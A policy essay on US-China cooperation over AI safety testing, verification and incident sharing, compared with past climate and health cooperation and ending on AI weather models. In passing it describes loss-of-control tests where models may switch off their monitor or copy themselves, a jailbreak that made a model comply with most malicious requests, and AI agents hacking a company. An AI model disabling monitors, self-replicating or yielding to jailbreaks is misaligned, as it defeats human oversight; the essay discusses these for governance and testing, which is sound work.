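Anyone who can use an AI model can test it for dangerous abilities, whereas no outsider can test a rival's nuclear command system. Developers call this testing model evaluation and usually do it before release. Bessent expects the two governments to exchange "best practices" on evaluation, though neither has explained what that would include. His wording in May 2026 left little room for Chinese ideas. He said the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" on AI models and "roll those out to the world", as quoted in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

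### What testers could tell each other

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Its staff decide how much help would be too much. They write tasks and an answer key, then give the tasks to two groups of volunteers, one with the model and one with only the internet. If the group with the model does much better, that suggests the model gives too much help. The table lists what the company or its government could share about this test, from least to most sensitive.

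| What they share | In the virus example | What the other side gains | What it might learn that it should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and risk categories | How much help is too much | A common vocabulary | Very little |
| Test procedures | Two groups, with and without the model | A way to run the same test at home | Techniques that bring out a model's full ability |
| Results | How much better the group with the model did | Early warning of what new models can do | How advanced an unreleased model is |
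| Test material | The tasks and the answer key | Scores that both sides can compare directly | Expert knowledge about the virus |
| Access to the model | The model itself, perhaps without safeguards | An independent check of the company's claims | The model's weaknesses, and how to copy its abilities |

The two governments have agreed on the broadest categories of risk. The Bletchley Declaration, which both signed in 2023, mentions risks from "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control", as quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). They have not agreed on thresholds, such as how much help with a virus would make a model too dangerous to release.

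A government that shared its best techniques for testing AI models could help a rival get more out of its own models. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that testers try to draw the best possible performance out of a model, because a careless test could miss a dangerous ability. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products. Sharing test material carries a similar risk, since a good measure of a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to build that ability track their progress.

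The paper, by 22 researchers, none of them at a Chinese institution, examines four areas of technical work. For each, the researchers asked whether cooperation would advance AI in general, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets or create an opening for sabotage. They judged that research on verification and the writing of shared protocols would be easier than sharing infrastructure or evaluation methods. They relied on expert judgement rather than an experiment, and weighed only the risks of cooperation, not the benefits. They don't advise governments to avoid evaluation, and note that tests for false or biased answers reveal far less than tests for hacking.

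An exchange of best practices could therefore begin with the first row of the table and the less sensitive parts of the second. Test material might follow if technology allows. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure environments that let an outsider run a test without seeing the test data.

### How similar are the two countries' tests?

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in their original languages, including laws, standards, company white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models. It sorts 430 passages from these documents by the risk or policy they discuss, and grades the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak.

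One paper found strong overlap between the US and China on reliability and on telling users how a system works. Both countries also supported using AI to make AI safer. Overlap was moderate on dangerous abilities and evaluation, and weak on privacy, legal liability and the disclosure of information. The weak overlap on disclosure makes an exchange harder to plan.

"Moderate" also covers tests with very different purposes. In 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, ran safety tests covering more than 20 items, with hazardous chemicals listed under illegal content alongside gambling and pornography. Its testers mainly checked whether a model would say something forbidden. The test in American documents was whether a model made it easier to build a weapon than the internet already does. A model that recites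 a dangerous recipe from an old encyclopedia could fail the Chinese test and pass the American one. The Chinese test could also pass a model that refuses every obvious question but gives real help to an expert who splits the work into innocent-looking steps.

The paper is good evidence of what officials and companies wrote by early 2024, but weaker evidence of current policy. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden order that Trump later rescinded. Chinese policy has since moved closer to the American documents. A September 2025 framework from a national standards committee discusses both loss of control and the use of AI to make biological and chemical weapons.

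Siddiqui and colleagues recommend two separate sets of talks. The governments would discuss tests for abilities that affect national security, with a subgroup on keeping advanced AI from non-state actors. Standards bodies would discuss reliability and other ordinary product safety issues. The separation makes sense because engineers could agree on how to test a customer-service program without waiting for the security talks.

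### Biology, hacking and loss of control

The United States and China agree on the aim of preventing biological weapons, and both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them. But they can safely share very little detail about how they test AI models for this risk. They could tell each other which abilities they test for, what level of ability they consider dangerous, and how companies screen customers who ask for help with dangerous organisms. They shouldn't exchange detailed tasks and answer keys, because a good set would teach people how to make the weapons.

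Access to the models themselves is even less likely. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, accuses Russia, China and North Korea of still developing biological weapons. He also wants the United States to deny their researchers access to the models most capable in biology. China denies having such a weapons programme. A ban would also affect Chinese scientists who work on vaccines. The two governments do not need to settle their disagreement over access before comparing thresholds.

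Information about hacking is harder still to share, because both governments hack. A list of the systems a new model can break into would help the other country's spies, and testing the danger to a country's own power grid requires detailed knowledge of the grid. The best information to share is whatever has lost most of its value to an attacker, such as flaws engineers have already fixed, or the methods of criminals whom both countries want to stop. Analysts cited by Fudan University worry that criminals or terrorists could use advanced models to disrupt the global financial system, which would hurt banks in both countries.

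Testers could also compare how they distinguish attackers from defenders, since safeguards that stop a company from defending itself are a practical problem for developers in both countries. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council that the staff used an open Chinese model instead.

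Tests for loss of control are probably the best candidates for a detailed exchange. In a typical test, engineers give a model a task in a closed environment, leave it an opportunity to switch off its monitor or copy itself elsewhere, and see whether it does. Such a test reveals little about viruses or power grids, and neither government benefits if the other's model escapes. Bucknall and colleagues also think that it would be less risky for rivals to evaluate the software that supervises a model than the model itself.

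The exchange would still need some secrecy. If a test scenario gets into the training data for later models, those models may do well because they have seen the test before. Delangue wants to go further and make companies share full "agent traces", the records of every step an agent takes. These would be very useful to investigators, but they could also show competitors how the agent works, so companies would probably resist.

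### Keeping models from terrorists and criminals

China did not include Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors in its May announcement. On September 23, however, its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for firm action against the misuse of AI by terrorist organisations, extremists and cross-border criminal groups, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Both governments have therefore stated the aim publicly but separately.

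They disagree much more about how to achieve it. Fu used the same speech to encourage open-source AI, and several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company can close a criminal's account if its model runs only on its own computers, but once it publishes the weights, it cannot take them back or stop criminals from removing the safeguards. Taken literally, Bessent's aim would mean ending the publication of powerful models, which China is very unlikely to accept.

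A compromise might cover what developers do before publishing a model's weights. They could test the model with its safeguards removed, since criminals will remove them anyway, and keep the weights private if the model crossed an agreed threshold. They could also leave the most dangerous material out of the training data. Some American companies publish weights too, so such a rule would apply to both countries.

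Protecting model weights from theft should be an easier subject. Siddiqui and colleagues found the need for this stressed in documents from both countries, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest common standards that would not reveal any company's own security measures. But neither government would be keen to help the other improve its security, because good protection against criminals also works against foreign intelligence services.

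### Would safety knowledge help a rival build better AI?

Critics of cooperation on AI safety have a good technical argument. Some safety methods also make models more capable, so an American laboratory that helped a Chinese one with safety might also help it catch up. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. This can make the model less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes it better at following instructions. Similarly, a model that rarely fails is safer, but it is also more useful to an army or a company.

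Whether sharing improves the other side's AI depends on what is shared. A method for proving how much computing power a company used does not make its model more capable, and neither does a common definition of an incident. Bucknall and colleagues also cite a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons, and the United States was safer if Soviet weapons had them.

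The comparison is limited, because engineers can separate a lock from a bomb more easily than they can separate a model's good behaviour from its other abilities. The critics are right about training methods and the best techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. Their argument is weak when applied to definitions, incident standards and most tests of whether a model stops when told to. It is also weaker for methods that Chinese laboratories already know, such as human feedback, which they have known about for years.

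### Who would do the testing?

The obvious choice on the American side is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. CAISI tests American companies' models under voluntary agreements, and the Commerce Department also told it to assess the AI systems of "adversaries".

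CAISI has already tested Chinese models without China's help, because it can download them. In September 2025 it reported that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the findings as a warning against relying on foreign AI. Chinese officials would expect similar treatment of any results they handed over, so an agreement to share results would need a rule on who may publish them.

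China has no single equivalent. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in public in February 2025, is a network of universities and institutes that represents Chinese experts abroad. Institutes such as CAICT and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory do the testing. CAICT has also organised voluntary safety commitments, which 17 Chinese companies signed in the first round. In 2025 the Shanghai laboratory published tests for hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. These tests are much closer to American practice than CAICT's 2024 tests, which makes the laboratory a natural partner for a technical exchange.

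There is no public record of official American and Chinese bodies testing a model together. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, and a wider network of such institutes, which does not include China, has run trial tests using British and Singaporean software.

In a simple first joint test, CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory could each download the same published model, check that their files are identical, and measure how often the model stops a task when told to. They would then compare scores and try to explain any difference. Neither side would need special access or have to reveal secrets, and they would be working together, which the September agreement does not require. Joint tests of closed models would be much harder to arrange. American testers can already download many of the best Chinese models, so the US government would gain little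 by opening its companies' unreleased models in return for access to Chinese ones.

### How could one side check the other's claims?

A shared result is useful only if the other side believes it. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which discovers something about a model, from verification, which confirms or refutes a claim about it. One such claim is that a developer trained a model only on the data it declared. Suppose the two countries agreed that developers must leave certain data about dangerous viruses out of training. An inspector could check this with a simplified version of the method in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), one of the works they cite:

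1. The developer divides the training into, say, 100 stretches and saves a copy of the model at the beginning and end of each.
2. During training, it gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of every copy and of the data for every stretch. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, but it doesn't reveal what the file contains.
3. When training is over, the inspector chooses some stretches at random.
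4. The developer produces the saved copies and data for those stretches, and the inspector checks them against the fingerprints.
5. The inspector searches the data for forbidden material, then repeats the training for each chosen stretch.
6. If the outcome closely matches the next saved copy, the declared data was probably the real data. A large difference suggests that the developer used something else.

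If a developer secretly used forbidden data in 5 of the 100 stretches, an inspector who repeated 20 stretches would have about a 68% chance of choosing at least one of the five. Repeating 40 would raise the chance to about 93%. But repeating even 20 takes about a fifth of the computing power used in the original training, which is a great deal for a frontier model.

Besides its cost, inspection gives the inspector access to the model and its training data, which are among the company's most valuable secrets. The two sides could do the work on sealed computers, if they could agree on ones they both trust. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing what went into it, would be better, but current versions are far too slow for the largest models. Neither method would reveal a second model that the developer had secretly trained elsewhere.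 To find one, inspectors would have to account for the computing power in data centres, where they might also learn about the owner's hardware and security systems.

A rival that helped write the inspection software might also hide a flaw in it and use that to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest writing the software in public and paying people who find faults. Despite these problems, they consider verification one of the easier areas for joint research, because scientists can develop a method long before any government agrees to let inspectors in. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when they measured nuclear tests at each other's sites.

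### The proposal to the Security Council

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a sequence of steps that included testing and verification when he spoke to the UN Security Council on September 23, 2026, the day Xi arrived in Washington. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that France called the meeting, the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei saw two main risks, misuse and models that advance beyond their developers' control, and wanted the Council to begin with narrow agreements.

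His example was a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. After that, governments would build systems to assess advanced models and verify each other's promises. They would then develop common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying each other of incidents that affect global security, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

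The ban looks easy because it would add very little to existing law. The Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits developing these weapons by any method, and Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires every state to outlaw their development by non-state actors. A new agreement would be useful mainly if it gave AI developers specific duties, such as testing every frontier model for the ability to help develop biological weapons and closing the accounts of suspicious users.

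The Convention also has no system of verification, so a ban that relied on it would start without the checks that Amodei's next stage is supposed to provide. Fluegel (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment reported that Trump promised in September 2025 to help enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system". That system would use AI to look for forbidden weapons, while Amodei wants governments to check the AI itself. The two ideas could support each other, but Trump's promise does not commit the United States to checks on AI.

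Others at the meeting supported parts of the plan. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, and for secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could share new threats. The scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the Bucknall paper, wanted a common definition of an AI incident. Delangue was more worried about power concentrating in a few companies and countries, and recommended open-source tools. He has a commercial interest in those tools, but Roytburg argues that Delangue's rivals have one in strict testing rules, which a few rich companies could meet most easily. Chinese officials also have another reason to be wary of Amodei's plan, because in May his company published a report warning that Chinese laboratories could exploit loopholes in American chip controls.

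The two governments gave nearly opposite answers. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Fu repeated China's position that the United Nations should take the lead. A worldwide version of the plan therefore faces American opposition, though Britain intends to seek a single set of safety standards when it leads the G20 in 2027.

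Kratsios's objection would not rule out a narrower agreement. Trump and Xi could each promise that their country's developers will test frontier models before release for their ability to help with biological weapons, and name the office that will receive the results. This would require no new institution or exchange of test material, and it would leave each government in charge of its own companies, as both have always insisted.

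## What does past cooperation on climate and health show?

Trump and Xi could each make a promise about testing models in their own country, as Barack Obama and Xi did with emissions. In November 2014, Obama and Xi jointly announced in Beijing a separate emissions target for each country. Thirteen months later, nearly 200 countries adopted the Paris Agreement, which also lets each country set its own target. The US and Chinese governments had worked together on infectious disease for even longer, but little of their cooperation on either climate or disease remained by 2026.

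### The climate targets of 2014

The United States promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, according to the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation*. China aimed to have its carbon dioxide emissions peak around 2030 and to get about 20% of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels by then. Neither country's targets depended on whether the other met its own.

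The announcement helped to end an old argument over whether developing countries should have emissions targets. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set targets only for developed countries, and the United States never ratified it, partly because China had no target. Once China had named a date for its emissions to peak, that objection was much weaker, and other developing countries found it harder to promise nothing. The two countries also helped the Paris Agreement take effect, which required at least 55 countries producing at least 55% of global emissions to join. Together they produced almost 40% (Barnes, Dai and Luh, 2020, *How the US and China Could Renew Cooperation on Climate Change*). Other governments might have reached an agreement without them, but it very likely would not have taken effect within a year.

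In *Four lessons from 30 years of US-China climate cooperation*, Wang and Bland give much of the credit to the close relationship between John Kerry, then secretary of state, and the Chinese negotiator Xie Zhenhua. Domestic interest probably mattered more. Chinese cities had terrible smog and the government already wanted to burn less coal, so the target let it take international credit for a policy it needed anyway. By 2024 China was getting almost 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources, six years ahead of its target date. American emissions that year were only about a fifth below their 2005 level, which put the US target for 2025 out of reach. Obama's main measure for power stations, the Clean Power Plan, never took effect.

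Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. His administration also ended a ten-year framework for energy and environmental cooperation and a working group on climate change, according to Barnes and colleagues. These arrangements lasted only as long as both governments wanted them, although Wang and Bland argue that such frameworks keep cooperation going through political trouble. Cooperation between China and California continued because it didn't depend on the president.

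### From Glasgow to the coal deal

Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement in February 2021. That November, in Glasgow, Kerry and Xie agreed to create a new working group, but it had made little progress when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, suspended the climate talks three days after she arrived. It did not accuse the United States of breaking a promise on climate. Biden and Xi agreed to resume cooperation in Bali three months later, but Kerry did not return to Beijing until July 2023.

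The *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (Kerry and Xie, 2023) finally put the working group into operation in November 2023. Much of the statement consists of plans for further discussion, but two of its promises are easy to check. Each country would aim to advance at least five large carbon capture projects by 2030, and each would set a national target for 2035 that covered its whole economy and all greenhouse gases.

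Both governments later announced targets with that scope. Biden's administration did so in December 2024, a month before he left office. Xi followed in September 2025 with a cut of 7–10% from China's peak, which independent analysts considered far too small to meet the Paris goals. The wider scope can't be credited to the statement alone, because the UN climate conference of December 2023 also encouraged every country to adopt it. Wang and Bland note, however, that some of the conference's wording came from Sunnylands.

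The working group met in Washington in May 2024 and in Beijing that September. At the first meeting, officials compared policies and planned a summit on methane and an event for states and provinces, according to Tsinghua University's *Readout on Meeting of the U.S.-China Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action*. These were modest results, but the group had two named leaders and a list of subjects. There is no public sign that it has met since Trump returned to office.

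The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on January 27, 2026, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. It is due to leave the underlying UN climate convention in February 2027. In June, China's environment minister said the absence of some countries would not "even slow down" the UN process, as reported in AsiaOne's *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says* (2026).

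The two governments now make energy agreements about fossil fuels instead. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 1 October 2026* (2026) reports that the two sides avoided climate at the September summit, but China promised to buy 10 million tonnes of American coal a year in 2027 and 2028, about 2% of its coal imports. Belinda Schaepe, an analyst at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, took Xi's silence on climate as a sign that China was looking for partners elsewhere. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026) reports that the two countries and Russia agreed in Shenzhen in November to increase supplies of refined oil products, but gave no timetable.

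### Influenza, SARS and Ebola

American and Chinese health agencies signed their first formal agreement on influenza in 1989. Many people in China live close to pigs and poultry, and flu viruses can move among them and change. Early samples from China therefore help scientists everywhere choose the strains for each year's vaccine. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) helped Chinese doctors collect samples and improve their laboratories. In return, it received hundreds of samples a year.

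The political scientist Deborah Seligsohn, in *The Key Role of Multilateral Coordination in the U.S.-China Health Relationship*, argues that the World Health Organization (WHO) made this cooperation much easier. The WHO gives its best influenza laboratories the title of Collaborating Center, and in 2004 the two countries made that title a goal for China's disease agency. Chinese scientists could then cite a clear international standard when asking their government for money. China won the title within a few years. By 2014 almost 400 Chinese laboratories could identify viruses from their genetic material, up from about one in each of 31 provinces.

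The Chinese government also had a strong reason to improve public health. SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in late 2002. Local officials hid it from Beijing, and the WHO first heard of it from an unofficial source. After that embarrassment, China spent heavily on public health, and in 2005 China and the United States signed a broad agreement on new infectious diseases.

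Years of joint work did not make Chinese officials open about every outbreak. In 1998, after almost two decades of US–China cooperation on health, a WHO mission that included American experts went to southern China to look for the source of a lethal bird flu. According to Seligsohn, the visitors found the live-bird markets closed, and officials showed them a video of a modern farm instead of a typical one. The two countries found it much easier to build laboratories together than to investigate a possible failure.

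The 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa was politically easier to cooperate on because it had started in neither country. Gayle Smith helped lead the American response from the White House and describes it in *How Foes Can Defeat a Common Enemy*. She and Ryan Hass, then the White House's China director and later a critic of the Geneva AI talks, went to see the Chinese ambassador. Smith showed him a graph of how fast the disease would spread without more help. China then sent more aid, including mobile laboratories, and American soldiers helped unload Chinese planes. Experts from both countries worked together in laboratories in Sierra Leone.

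China also had investments and thousands of workers in the region, and Smith thinks it wanted recognition as a responsible power. Earlier cooperation helped too. Twenty-four of the Chinese experts sent to West Africa had graduated from a training programme that the CDC had supported for 15 years, according to the Carter Center. But China gave far less than the United States, and although officers from both armed forces attended the same planning meetings, they did not coordinate their work on the ground.

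### Fewer staff, then Covid-19

Health cooperation was already declining before the coronavirus appeared. The 2005 agreement lapsed in 2017, and in 2018 China failed to share samples of a dangerous bird flu despite repeated American requests. Using CDC figures, the fact-checker Jon Greenberg (2020) found in *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0* that the agency's staff in China fell from 47 people to 14.

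| CDC staff in China | Before the cuts | December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, all programmes | 8 | 3 |
| Chinese, all programmes | 39 | 11 |
| Americans in the outbreak programme | 4 | 0 |
| Chinese in the outbreak programme | 10 | 5 |

The trade war was only one reason for the cuts. The outbreak programme relied on about $600 million that Congress had provided for work worldwide after Ebola, and the money ran out in 2019. China also needed less help, because the earlier work had succeeded. One of the Americans who left was an epidemiologist based in China's disease control agency, who went home in July 2019, according to KFF's *CDC Epidemiologist Embedded With China’s Disease Control Agency Left Post In July*.

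No one can know whether she would have learned of Covid-19 early enough to make a difference. Tom Frieden, a former head of the CDC, told Greenberg that more Americans in the office might have helped. But a foreign adviser can pass on only what her hosts know and are willing to tell her. Local officials in Wuhan punished a doctor for warning colleagues, and people in the national agency may not have known much more than the public did.

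Each government then blamed the other. Trump spoke of the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought it to Wuhan. According to CSIS's *Finding Safe Harbors for Development Impact*, people regarded health as a safe harbour from politics until the pandemic. In a survey the essay cites of researchers at 83 American universities, nearly 20% of Chinese scientists said they had ended or suspended work with colleagues in China earlier than planned. Officials also became cautious, because approving a joint project might look like endorsing the other government.

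The United States completed its withdrawal from the WHO in January 2026. China remains a member and has promised the WHO an extra $500 million over five years. The two governments can still discuss disease directly, but they no longer share membership of the organisation that used to help them when direct talks were difficult. The results published after the September summit include no new work on disease.

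### Linkage and the Taiwan problem

Linkage means making cooperation on one subject depend on the other side's conduct on another. *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* (Thomas Shattuck, 2026) traces the modern policy to President Richard Nixon, who thought the Soviet Union should not benefit from cooperation in one area while exploiting tension elsewhere. Governments can also negotiate issues separately. In the 1980s, Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to discuss medium-range missiles apart from a wider arms control package, which made a treaty possible.

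China's response to Pelosi's visit is an example of linkage. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that China was cancelling three sets of military talks and suspending cooperation on illegal immigrants, criminal cases, transnational crime, narcotics and climate. Shattuck argues that China chose these subjects because losing them would hurt the United States more. The Chinese government explained its choice in terms of trust. *China suspends climate talks with US* (Hou, 2022) quotes a senior climate expert who called political trust "a fundamental premise of any cooperation". On that view, a government cannot expect joint work on climate to repair a relationship that it is damaging elsewhere.

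Shattuck thinks the AI talks are at "immense risk" of the same treatment, because they are now an American priority and any new dispute over Taiwan could interrupt them. The risk is serious, but events in 2024 make it look less certain. That July, China suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. It did not suspend the AI dialogue, and a month later it was planning a second round.

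China may also have more to lose this time. Xi has repeatedly asked for cooperation on AI, and the dialogue now runs through the officials who negotiate trade, a subject that China left off its 2022 list. The link to trade may protect the AI talks from a dispute over Taiwan, but it also exposes them to disputes over tariffs. Drawing on the Ebola response, Smith advised keeping work on a shared problem separate from the wider relationship, whereas the present arrangement ties them together.

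### Did cooperation improve the relationship?

If joint work on climate or health improved relations, relations should have been better after the work than before it, and the improvement should not have started before the work did.

| Cooperation | The relationship beforehand | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Disease work after SARS, from 2003 | Growing trade and regular contacts | Joint work on several outbreaks, then a trade war in 2018 and blame over Covid-19 |
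| Climate targets and Ebola, 2014 | Regular summits, with disputes over hacking, trade and Taiwan | The Paris Agreement, while most of the disputes continued |
| Glasgow declaration, November 2021 | Poor | China suspended climate talks nine months later |
| Sunnylands statement, November 2023 | Poor but improving | Biden and Xi restored military talks and agreed to discuss AI |

The Sunnylands statement is the best candidate for a case in which climate cooperation improved wider relations, but the decision to improve them seems to have come first. In July 2023, just after Kerry's talks in Beijing, the United States Institute of Peace suggested that easy "wins" on climate could help the relationship heal, and four months later relations were better. But the secretary of state and the treasury secretary had both visited Beijing before Kerry did. Climate gave the presidents something to announce,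 but Kerry and Xie published their statement the day before a summit that the two governments had already arranged.

The Glasgow declaration shows that the two countries can reach an agreement when relations are bad, but also that such an agreement gives little protection. Neither the climate nor the health record contains a clear case in which joint work settled an unrelated dispute, and successful cooperation on Ebola did not make either government slower to blame the other in 2020. The practical benefits outlasted the goodwill. China kept its laboratories, and the Paris Agreement is still in force without the United States.

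### How AI differs

AI is one of the main things the two countries compete over. Many American officials see a commercial loss and a military danger when a Chinese company improves its AI models, whereas China's improvements to its influenza laboratories gave Americans better vaccines without any loss to them. On climate, governments now also compete over batteries, solar panels and the minerals needed to make them, but a country can still cut its emissions without making its rival weaker.

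The people who know most about AI also work for private companies. CDC scientists were government employees, so their agency could send them to Beijing and tell them what to share. Neither Bessent nor his Chinese counterpart has such authority over the engineers who build frontier models, although the Chinese government has more ways to pressure its companies. Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use and satellite data, but they can learn very little about a model that a company is still developing.

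Another problem is that AI changes faster than diplomacy. The influenza programme took decades to build, and the Sunnylands statement set goals seven and twelve years ahead. In the twenty-eight months between the Geneva talks and the next official session on AI, companies replaced their leading models several times. An agreement that names particular models or abilities could quickly go out of date. Officials would do better to agree on a procedure, like the health regulations' test for which outbreaks to report, and review it often.

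There has also been no AI disaster to convince the Chinese government, as SARS did, that it must change for its own sake. AI has no equivalent of the WHO, so the two governments will probably have to question each other directly, which was the hardest way to investigate bird flu.

AI does have two political advantages. Trump took the United States out of both the Paris Agreement and the WHO, but he has personally agreed to the AI dialogue, so it starts with the support of the president most likely to have cancelled it. The next president could still drop it, as Trump's team dropped the Geneva talks. The first steps also require far less than cutting emissions, which affects power stations and millions of jobs. An incident channel needs a few trained people at each end.

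The influenza programme suggests giving the officials involved a target that outsiders can measure. Each government could send the other a test message over the channel every week and publish how many were answered within an hour. Officials could then cite the response rate when they asked for staff, and the public would see if either government stopped answering after a dispute over Taiwan.

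## How could the two countries use AI together on climate and health?

Sun Chenghao has proposed pilot projects in which the two countries would use AI for climate monitoring, disaster management, farming, basic education, early warning of disease and forecasting cross-border epidemics. The projects would run within existing United Nations frameworks, and Sun expects them to bring only "a modest improvement" in relations. The proposal does not include a list of participating agencies, a budget or an end date. As of early December 2026 neither government had announced a joint project of this kind, although their weather agencies take part in the same international trials.

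Weather forecasting and outbreak warning are the easiest of these to examine in detail because both already have working systems. Better weather forecasts would also help with much of what Sun proposes on disasters and farming.

### How a model learns to forecast the weather

Conventional weather forecasts come from supercomputers that solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, while AI models learn from past weather. Most Chinese and American models train on ERA5, a European hourly reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940. ERA5 gives temperature, wind, humidity and other values at about a million points around the globe and at many heights above each one.

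GraphCast, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, works like this:

1. The model receives two snapshots of the atmosphere, one from now and one from six hours earlier.
2. It calculates how much each value will change over the next six hours and adds that change to the current value.
3. During training, software compares the result with what ERA5 shows for that moment, squares the errors and averages them. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the average, and repeats this over decades of weather.
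4. To forecast ten days ahead, the finished model treats its own output as the new "now" and repeats the calculation 40 times.

Because the errors are squared, training rewards blurred forecasts. Suppose a storm with winds of 30 metres per second is equally likely to hit either of two towns. A forecast that picks one town is perfect half the time and otherwise wrong by 30 in both places, so its squared errors add up to 900 on average. A forecast of 15 in both towns is always wrong by 15 in each, so its squared errors add up to only 450, even though neither town will have winds of 15.

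*WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts for 2024 from weather agencies around the world. Beyond day seven, the China Meteorological Administration's AI model had the smallest temperature errors, but it achieved this by smoothing away much of the detail. The other AI models did the same to a lesser degree.

Newer AI weather models produce many forecasts, and developers score the whole range against what happened. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, an October 2026 paper, finds that such models beat physics-based ones at forecasting record-breaking heat, which is a hard test for a system that learns from past weather. The paper also cautions that scores measured against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, probably favor the AI models.

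### How Chinese and American models compare

*ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on 820 heatwaves, cold spells, rainstorms and tropical cyclones from 2022 to 2025. It scored each model from 0 to 100 on how well it reproduced the relationships among wind, temperature and moisture. The last row shows the main physics-based model of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

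| Model | Developer | Overall | Heat | Rain | Tropical cyclones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FengWu | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 46.0 | 59.6 | 34.8 | 57.8 |
| Aurora | Microsoft | 42.6 | 54.4 | 29.8 | 62.1 |
| GraphCast | Google DeepMind | 42.4 | 56.2 | 32.0 | 60.9 |
| Pangu-Weather | Huawei | 42.1 | 55.6 | 31.3 | 58.4 |
| SFNO | NVIDIA | 38.0 | 50.7 | 27.0 | 58.6 |
| FourCastNet 3 | NVIDIA | 35.5 | 45.1 | 23.5 | 54.4 |
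| GFS (physics-based) | NOAA | 26.8 | 35.2 | 18.2 | 41.7 |

A Chinese model leads on heat and rain, and American models lead on cyclones. The results don't show which country is ahead now, because several of these models date from 2023 and the comparison leaves out Google's latest, *WeatherNext 3* (2026). The comparison is also somewhat unfair to NOAA's model, which started from different data. When Wang and colleagues scored that model against NOAA's own record of the weather, its overall score rose to 30.3, which was still lower than every AI model's score.

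The researchers work at Chinese institutions, including a supercomputing centre in Shenzhen that the United States put on its trade blacklist in 2021, but they could download and run the American models for the test without help. In the other direction, CIRA, a research institute in Colorado that works with NOAA, lists Huawei's Pangu-Weather among the models that scientists can run themselves.

The two governments' agencies also share forecasts. Both the CMA and NOAA contributed AI forecasts to the comparison by McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues, which is supported by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency. The comparison's 31-terabyte archive is open to anyone. In another trial, the CMA and a NOAA partner institute ran lightning forecasts for the same part of Asia, with plans to supply both sets of forecasts to the Vietnamese and Thai weather services (WMO, 2025).

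### What a joint weather project would add

Exchanging models would add very little, since so many are public. A joint project would be more useful if it added unpublished observations and tested the models in real time on a warning that people need. The United States already publishes readings from its weather radars and many rain gauges, so most of the new data would have to come from China or the country that receives the warnings.

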